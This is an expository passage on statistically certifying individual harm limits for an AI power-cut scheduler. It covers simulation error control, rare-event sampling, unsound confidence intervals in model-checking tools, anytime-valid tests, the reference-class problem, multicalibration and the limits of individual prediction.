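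*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) describes Holm's procedure, a refinement that works however the tests depend on one another. The operator sorts the residents by strength of evidence, tests the strongest case at δ/N, the next at δ/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. If everybody has a clean record, the first case is no stronger than the others and still has to pass at δ/N, so the operator needs just as many runs. But if everyone except the 50 ventilator users has a clean record after 2.31 million runs, the tests for those 50 start at δ/50, and each can pass with up to five harms instead of none.

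**Uniform convergence.** Some inequalities bound a whole family of probabilities without dividing δ among them. A later paper by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, uses one to bound the error in an entire distribution curve. If each run records the longest cut on a line, the curve gives the risk for every possible battery life, including those nobody has listed. However, the margin of error is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), so a margin of 1 in 100,000 takes 38 billion runs. Testing only the shortest battery life that the promise covers takes far fewer runs, and is enough as long as longer battery life is never more dangerous.

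Researchers who run thousands of tests often limit only the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of findings that are false. *AdaStop* (2023) contrasts this with limiting the probability of even one false finding, as the union bound does. For the power cuts, a false finding is a certificate for somebody over the limit. A false discovery rate of 0.1% would allow 10,000 false certificates among 10 million. If all 50 ventilator users received false certificates and nobody else did, the rate would be only 5 in a million, but the operator would have broken its promise to each of them.

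### Making rare harms more frequent

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes two families of methods for simulating rare events. *Importance sampling* changes the model so that the event happens more often, and weights each run to compensate. For example, a storm with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 could appear in half of the runs, and each of those runs would count as 1/50,000 of a run.

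This is risky if harm can happen in more than one way. Suppose these storms give a ventilator user a risk of 2 in a million and heatwaves add 20 in a million, but the modeller makes only the storms more frequent. In 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no harmful heatwave is 98%. The estimate is then near 2 in a million with a narrow confidence interval, although the true risk is 22 in a million. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that general-purpose methods can dangerously underestimate risk in this way. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) adds that the results may not reveal the error, and requires the altered model to cover every main route to failure.

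*Importance splitting* leaves the probabilities unchanged and divides the path to harm into stages. The simulator copies the runs that reach one stage and continues the copies from there. If 1 run in 100 drains a battery to half, 1 in 50 of those drains it to a tenth and 1 in 20 of those ends in harm, the risk is 1 in 100,000. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) prefers splitting because the error of importance sampling is hard to bound formally. But *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes the usual guarantee for simulation estimates as asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the number of runs grows without limit. That is not enough for a sound verifier. Stages that lead to harm for one resident may be useless for another, so these methods also tend to lose the advantage of covering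 everyone in each run.

*Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) describes a method for power grids that avoids the worst of these problems. It starts with a list of rare events whose separate probabilities can be calculated, such as dangerous strains on particular connections. Each run picks one event, with a chance proportional to its probability, and simulates the grid given that this event happens. The sum of the separate probabilities is then divided by S, the number of listed events that occur in the run. The average of this result over all runs estimates the probability that at least one event occurs. If no run contains two events together, the estimate equals the union bound, which is never below the true probability. In a test with 5,772 constraints, 10,000 runs were enough to estimate a probability below 10^−22 with a typical error of about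 0.24%.

The same sampling can work for a per-person bound. Suppose residents can come to harm only if at least one listed event happens, and the probabilities of those events add up to 1 in 1,000. Anyone whose risk is over the limit of 1 in 100,000 would then come to harm in at least 1% of the sampled runs, because 1 in 100,000 is 1% of 1 in 1,000. About 2,300 clean runs could therefore replace 2.3 million, for all 10 million residents at once. But the list has to be complete, because the sampled runs never include harm from an unlisted event.

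### Tools that report invalid intervals

Ordinary simulation can also produce false certificates if the software uses the wrong interval. The textbook 95% interval for n runs is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate)/n). If no run produces harm, the estimate and the interval's width are both zero, so even ten runs would seem to prove that the risk is exactly zero. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, find that the textbook and Wilson intervals can be invalid for tiny probabilities, while the exact interval is always valid. They also warn against using the number of observed events to judge whether the sample is large enough, because that judgement depends on the same kind of approximation.

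Budde and colleagues (2024) call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, whatever that value is. In one of their examples, the average depends entirely on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A supposed 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time, roughly the chance that 500 runs include that outcome at least once.

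They also surveyed the default methods for estimating probabilities in existing tools:

| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Runs until the interval is narrow enough |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Sound | Not offered |
| COSMOS | Sound | Unsound |
| FIG | Unsound | Unsound |
| HYPEG | Not offered | Unsound |
| MODES (earlier version) | Sound | Unproven |
| MultiVeStA | Not offered | Unsound |
| Plasma Lab | Sound | Sound |
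| PRISM | Unsound | Unsound |
| SBIP | Unsound | Sound |
| SMC Storm | Not offered | Unproven |
| UPPAAL SMC | Sound | Unsound |

These are defaults from 2024 or earlier, and users can often choose another method; PRISM, for instance, offers four. Budde and colleagues also changed their tool, MODES, to prefer sound methods.

The last column is worse because many tools compute a new interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with the exact method, because the interval's width depends on the same random results as the estimate. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) uses a similar loop, drawing runs until the exact method reaches the desired confidence.

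### Repeated checks and changing schedules

An operator that keeps testing until it gets the answer it wants has the same problem. If Ines's risk is just above the limit, she passes a single test at δ = 0.001 about once in 1,000 attempts. Her chance of passing at least once in 1,000 fresh attempts is 63%. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, find this mistake in most earlier work on checking systems with unknown probabilities by alternating between sampling and analysis.

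One solution is a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such tests as bets against a hypothesis that are fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) tests the kind of hypothesis needed here, that an event has at least a given probability.

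For resident i, the bettor starts with 1 and plays against the hypothesis that p_i is at least ε. After each run, the bettor's money is multiplied by

- (1 − ε/10)/(1 − ε) if the resident is unharmed, a gain of about 9 in a million;
- 1/10 if the resident comes to harm.

If p_i is ε or more, the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (2026) uses for the same purpose, the chance that the money *ever* exceeds 10^10 is then at most 1 in 10^10, which is δ/N. The operator can certify the resident as soon as the money passes 10^10. This takes 2.56 million runs if no harm occurs, plus 256,000 for each harm. A resident whose p_i is a tenth of ε needs about 3.4 million runs on average, and the slowest of 10 million such residents would need roughly 10 million runs.

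A new schedule or an updated world model needs fresh runs, because the old ones describe a different system. Each new check also needs its own share of δ if the operator wants all certificates, present and future, to be correct with a joint probability of 1 − δ. Kueffner and colleagues show that any division of δ works if the shares add up to no more than δ. For example, check j could receive 6δ/(π²j²). Under the zero-failure rule, the 100th check would then take 3.3 million runs. Halving the share at every check would raise that to 9.2 million. Kueffner and colleagues also find that shares should shrink slowly. Their tool, which combines such shares with tests that remain valid at every step, needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

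The operator also has to count the schedules it rejected. If it tries a million candidates on the same runs and picks one that passes, that schedule may have passed by luck. Dividing δ by a million as well as by N corrects for this and raises the zero-failure requirement to 3.7 million runs. If an AI system learned its schedule from the simulations, it may be impossible to say how many candidates it considered, so the operator should test the final schedule on runs that played no part in its design.

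Small updates may need no new runs. Suppose an update changes only how the scheduler responds to the failure of one substation, which has a 2-in-a-million chance of happening each year in the model. In years without that failure, the old and new versions make identical decisions, so the update can't raise anyone's annual risk by more than 2 in a million. If the operator has already certified that everyone's risk is at most 8 in a million, the update can bring it to at most 10 in a million, which is still within the limit.

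## Comparing the model's per-person risks with real data

If every resident has passed in millions of simulated years, the bound holds in the model, up to the small error probability δ. But the model's p_i may still be wrong for the real Ines, and more simulation can't show whether it is, because every run repeats the same mistakes. For example, if the model records a 90-minute battery and the real one now lasts 50 minutes, she will pass as easily in ten million runs as in two million.

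Optimisation can make this worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A scheduler that searches for schedules with low modelled risk will tend to find ones whose risk the model underestimates. They also argue that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. For example, a model could forecast demand perfectly and still leave out battery life.

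### One life, many groups

Ines lives through the year once and either comes to harm or doesn't. To check her probability of harm against data, we need many people like her, and the rate we find depends on what "like her" means. Suppose that last year 1% of all residents came to serious harm, as did 0.3% of women in their thirties and 8% of people with a ventilator at home. Ines belongs to all three groups. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who called the problem of choosing among such groups the problem of the reference class.

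Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers a man called Sam who wants to know his risk of dying within 12 months. Dawid calls the death rate among people who match Sam on age, smoking and a few other traits an *individualized* risk. It would be Sam's individual risk only if those traits captured everything relevant about him. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate stabilizes as we add more traits, and such evidence is hard to collect because fewer people match Sam each time, until only he is left.

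Dawid then reverses the approach by taking individual forecasts as given and looking for outcomes that discredit them. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance is right on average but fails once we look only at the odd-numbered days. The strictest version of this test compares forecasts with outcomes in every subset that can be picked out using the forecaster's own information. The forecasts of any two forecasters who pass must converge as the sequence of cases goes on forever. But a forecaster could typically change the forecasts for any finite number of people, such as the region's 10 million residents, and still pass, so even this test doesn't determine any one resident's risk.

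*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* replies that there is no problem to solve, because every probability is some model's prediction. That may be right philosophically, but the operator still has to decide which model to trust when making a promise to Ines.

### Asking for less than the true probability

Computer scientists have looked for standards that a model can meet without knowing anyone's true probability. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) describe two of these standards in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* and add their own procedure.

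*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to match outcomes in many overlapping groups. Among device users with a forecast of about 2%, about 2% should come to harm, and the same should hold for people over 80, for each district and for every other listed group. A multicalibrated model isn't systematically wrong about any large listed group Ines belongs to. Her own forecast may still be far too low, because forecasts that are too high for other people can offset the error.

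*Outcome indistinguishability*, from Dwork and colleagues (2021), compares the real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random from the model's probabilities. The model passes if no test in a chosen class can tell the two apart. In the stronger versions, the tests may also examine the model's forecasts or workings. If the model passes, Ines knows that none of those tests can show it to be wrong, but it may still be wrong about her. Roth and colleagues explain why with two possible worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain, and in the other, God picked the rainy days at random before time began. Rainfall records look the same in both. For the same reason, casualty records can't show whether the casualties came from a list of 100 names drawn up at random in advance.

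Roth and colleagues propose a procedure called Reconcile, which starts with two models that predict different risks for the same people. For the power cuts, two teams could build the models independently.

1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Split these people into those for whom the first model's forecast is higher and those for whom it is lower.
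3. Compare each model's average forecast in each group with the actual harm rate there. The two averages are further apart than the tolerance, so at least one of them is wrong by at least half of it.
4. Take the worst mismatch, giving more weight to larger groups, and shift that model's forecasts for the whole group by the difference.
5. Repeat until the models disagree about only a small share of people.

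Suppose the first model gives 20,000 device users an average risk of 3%, the second gives them 1%, and 2.8% of them come to harm. The second model's forecasts for all 20,000 then rise by 1.8 percentage points. Each correction reduces the model's mean squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the shift. The error can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to end.

Roth and colleagues stress that reconciling two models guarantees agreement, not truth, and the models can still disagree about 1% of people. They imagine a man called Kasey who is in that 1%. They can tell him nothing about his true probability, but so few people are in his position that society can refer his case to experts or give him the benefit of the doubt. Under a harm limit, giving him the benefit of the doubt would mean using the higher of his two risks. But 1% of the region is 100,000 people,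 and all 50 ventilator users could be among them.

Reconcile needs roughly 1/(a³t²) observations, ignoring constants and logarithms, where a is the share of people for whom the two models' predictions may still differ by more than t. One year of data on 10 million residents might therefore bring the predictions within one percentage point of each other for 90% of people. Bringing them within 1 in 100,000 for 99% of people would take about 10^16 observations, a billion times the region's population. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) applies the procedure to causal effects, which include risk increases.

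### What data can't guarantee without assumptions

Ines might want a guarantee that relies on data alone and holds for someone with exactly her characteristics. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why nobody can give her a useful one. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a probable range for their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. *Conditional coverage* rules this out by requiring the ranges to be right 95% of the time for every combination of characteristics.

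Earlier work had proved that conditional coverage is impossible to achieve in a meaningful way when characteristics vary continuously, as exact weight does. Without assumptions about how outcomes depend on characteristics, any method that achieves it produces ranges of infinite average length, because the data contain nobody exactly like Ines. Outcomes might vary smoothly among people close to her and jump at her exact combination of characteristics, and the data would look the same, so a method that has to be right even in that case can't rule out any outcome.

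Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. This hardly helps, because the requirement still applies to a group that contains all the method's errors. If the ranges are wrong for 0.5% of people overall, and those people all belong to one group that makes up a tenth of the population, the ranges are wrong for 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than making the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall.

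The limit also applies when the outcome is either harm or no harm. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that confidence intervals for each person's probability have a minimum average width, however much data there are, even if the intervals only have to be right for 95% of people. If everyone's true risk is 1%, Barber's formula gives a minimum width of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence and 95 points at 99.9% confidence. Both are far wider than the risk increase the operator wants to check, which is a thousandth of a percentage point.

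Several weaker guarantees are possible. A method can be right on average over the whole population, or within each of a fixed list of groups, such as age bands. It can also cover a family of overlapping groups, for instance everyone similar to a given patient, as long as the family is simple enough for the amount of data. Each person then gets the widest range that any of their groups requires.

The other option is to assume, for example, that similar people face similar risks. This is reasonable for batteries, since two of the same model and age should drain at similar rates. So a guarantee for Ines has to depend partly on the world model's account of how power cuts cause harm, and the operator should test that account against data.

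### Why casualty figures can't settle it

Suppose the operator compares two groups of n people each, one under the AI scheduler and one under the rotation rule. With a harm rate of about 1%, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99/n). To detect a true difference with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, that difference has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the level and 0.84 for the power). For a difference of 1 in 100,000, this gives

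n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99/(0.00001)² ≈ 1.6 billion people per group,

which is over 150 times the region's population.

If the whole region spent one year under each schedule, and the two years were otherwise alike, the operator could reliably detect an average increase only if it were at least about 12 times the limit, or some 1,250 extra victims. Because the test measures only the average, it would miss a schedule that killed all 50 ventilator users.

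### How well models predict individuals

Because casualty figures give little information about individual risks, it helps to know how well anyone can predict what happens to a particular person. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, researchers used data on American children and their families from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams took part, and one of the outcomes was eviction, which 6% of families in the training data had experienced. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

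Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, extended this to 484 outcomes from the same survey, with 2,121 families and up to 15,160 models per outcome. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62.

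More data may not solve this. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The best model built on registers of the whole population identified 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of the people it picked out had one. Its results barely improved beyond about 100,000 training cases. The best model built on a survey of 1,382 people identified 66%, and 91% of the people it picked out had a child. A simulation of the chance involved in conception and pregnancy suggested that a perfect model could have identified between 83% and 99% of the people who had a child. What people said about their own plans was the most valuable information, and a model that used nothing else did at least as well as 62% of the contest entries built on the survey. The operator may learn more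 by asking residents about their batteries than by buying a large database.

Low scores don't prove that a model's probabilities are wrong, though. If everyone has a 1% risk and the model gives everyone 1%, its R² is zero. If a model correctly gave the 50 ventilator users an added risk of 1% and everyone else none, its R² for predicting who the cuts harm would be only 0.01. It would still be the model the operator needs.

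A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy, measured by how close a twin's answer came to the person's on the scale, was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between twins and their humans was only 0.20. At group level, the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people.

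Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had more success with two-hour interviews of 1,052 American adults. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, except in the training row below, which uses a smaller open model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
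|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey, plus training | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Rich information clearly helps predict opinions, and it roughly halved most of the distortions in the sample's overall statistics. It didn't help predict choices in economic games played for real money, which are closer to what a harm model has to predict. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of a German survey panel from existing records. On 183 new questions, the best accuracy was 78.8% on the closeness measure, and the best correlation was 0.59.

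The people at the extremes matter most for a harm bound. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked GPT-4 and three smaller models to complete a personality questionnaire as particular social media users, given those users' posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. Predictions were best for people near the middle of each trait, and often stayed near the middle for people who scored higher or lower. These models are old, but a harm model with the same tendency would underestimate the highest risks.

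A model can also describe groups well without representing any individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) used no individual training records. On new questions, its simulated answers differed from the real distribution by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the national figures. On opinion surveys, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time. Group-level accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model is accurate about a particular resident.

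### What the operator can check

The steps that lead to harm happen far more often than harm itself, so they are easier to check. Take the earlier chain of events in which a battery drains to half, then to a tenth, and harm follows, with a total risk of 1 in 100,000. For the region's 100,000 device users, the model then expects these numbers:

| Event | Expected number a year | How precisely one year of data can check it |
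|---|---|---|
| Battery drains to half | 1,000 | To within about 6% |
| Battery drains to a tenth | 20 | To within about 45% |
| Harm | 1 | Hardly at all |

Devices that log each loss of mains power could supply the first two numbers. The operator can also compare the length of every real cut with the model's forecast and test batteries in people's homes. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen batteries all last as long as recorded, no more than about 1% of batteries fall short. That 1% could still be 1,000 people, so the operator should test all 50 ventilators.

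Comparing forecasts with harm rates in vulnerable groups can expose only large errors. If 5% of the 100,000 device users are seriously harmed in an ordinary year, the smallest increase we could reliably detect with a year of data under each schedule is about 0.27 percentage points, 270 times the limit. Roth and colleagues suggest a *contestable model*, which outsiders can challenge. Anyone, such as a patients' association, may name a group for which the average forecast looks wrong, and the model is changed if the data confirm the error. A single dataset can support a huge number of these challenges. But the procedure rejects groups that are too small to measure, and 50 people would almost certainly be too few.

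Incident reports do much better if investigators can trace each injury to a named person and a particular cut, because this removes the background of 100,000 unrelated cases a year. To allow for the baseline, the operator can replay each incident under the rotation rule and set aside those that the old rule would also have caused. If everyone's risk of a traced harm is within the limit, the expected number in any group is at most its size times ε. This gives natural triggers for withdrawing the certificate:

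| Group | Highest expected number a year | Trigger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ventilator users | 0.0005 | 1 victim | At most 1 in 2,000 |
| 100,000 device users | 1 | 6 victims | About 1 in 1,700 |
| All 10 million residents | 100 | 135 victims | About 1 in 2,000 |

The last two rows assume that incidents are independent, so a single blackout with many victims needs its own investigation. One death among ventilator users is strong evidence against the model, but a year without one only weakly supports it. Even if each of the 50 users had a 1% risk, the chance of no victims that year would be 61%.

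The operator has to name the groups before the year begins. Otherwise the reference-class problem returns, because after any death somebody can pick a group so small, such as people on one street with one type of battery, that a single death in it seems to show the model's risks were too low.

The certificate should lapse as soon as an assumption behind it fails, even if no one has been harmed. This could happen when a cut lasts longer than the longest in the model, or when a ventilator is found on a line that has none in the records. The operator also needs a fallback schedule. The old rotation rule is the obvious choice, but it would have cut off Ines from seven to nine, so the operator should protect the people the rule endangers before using it.
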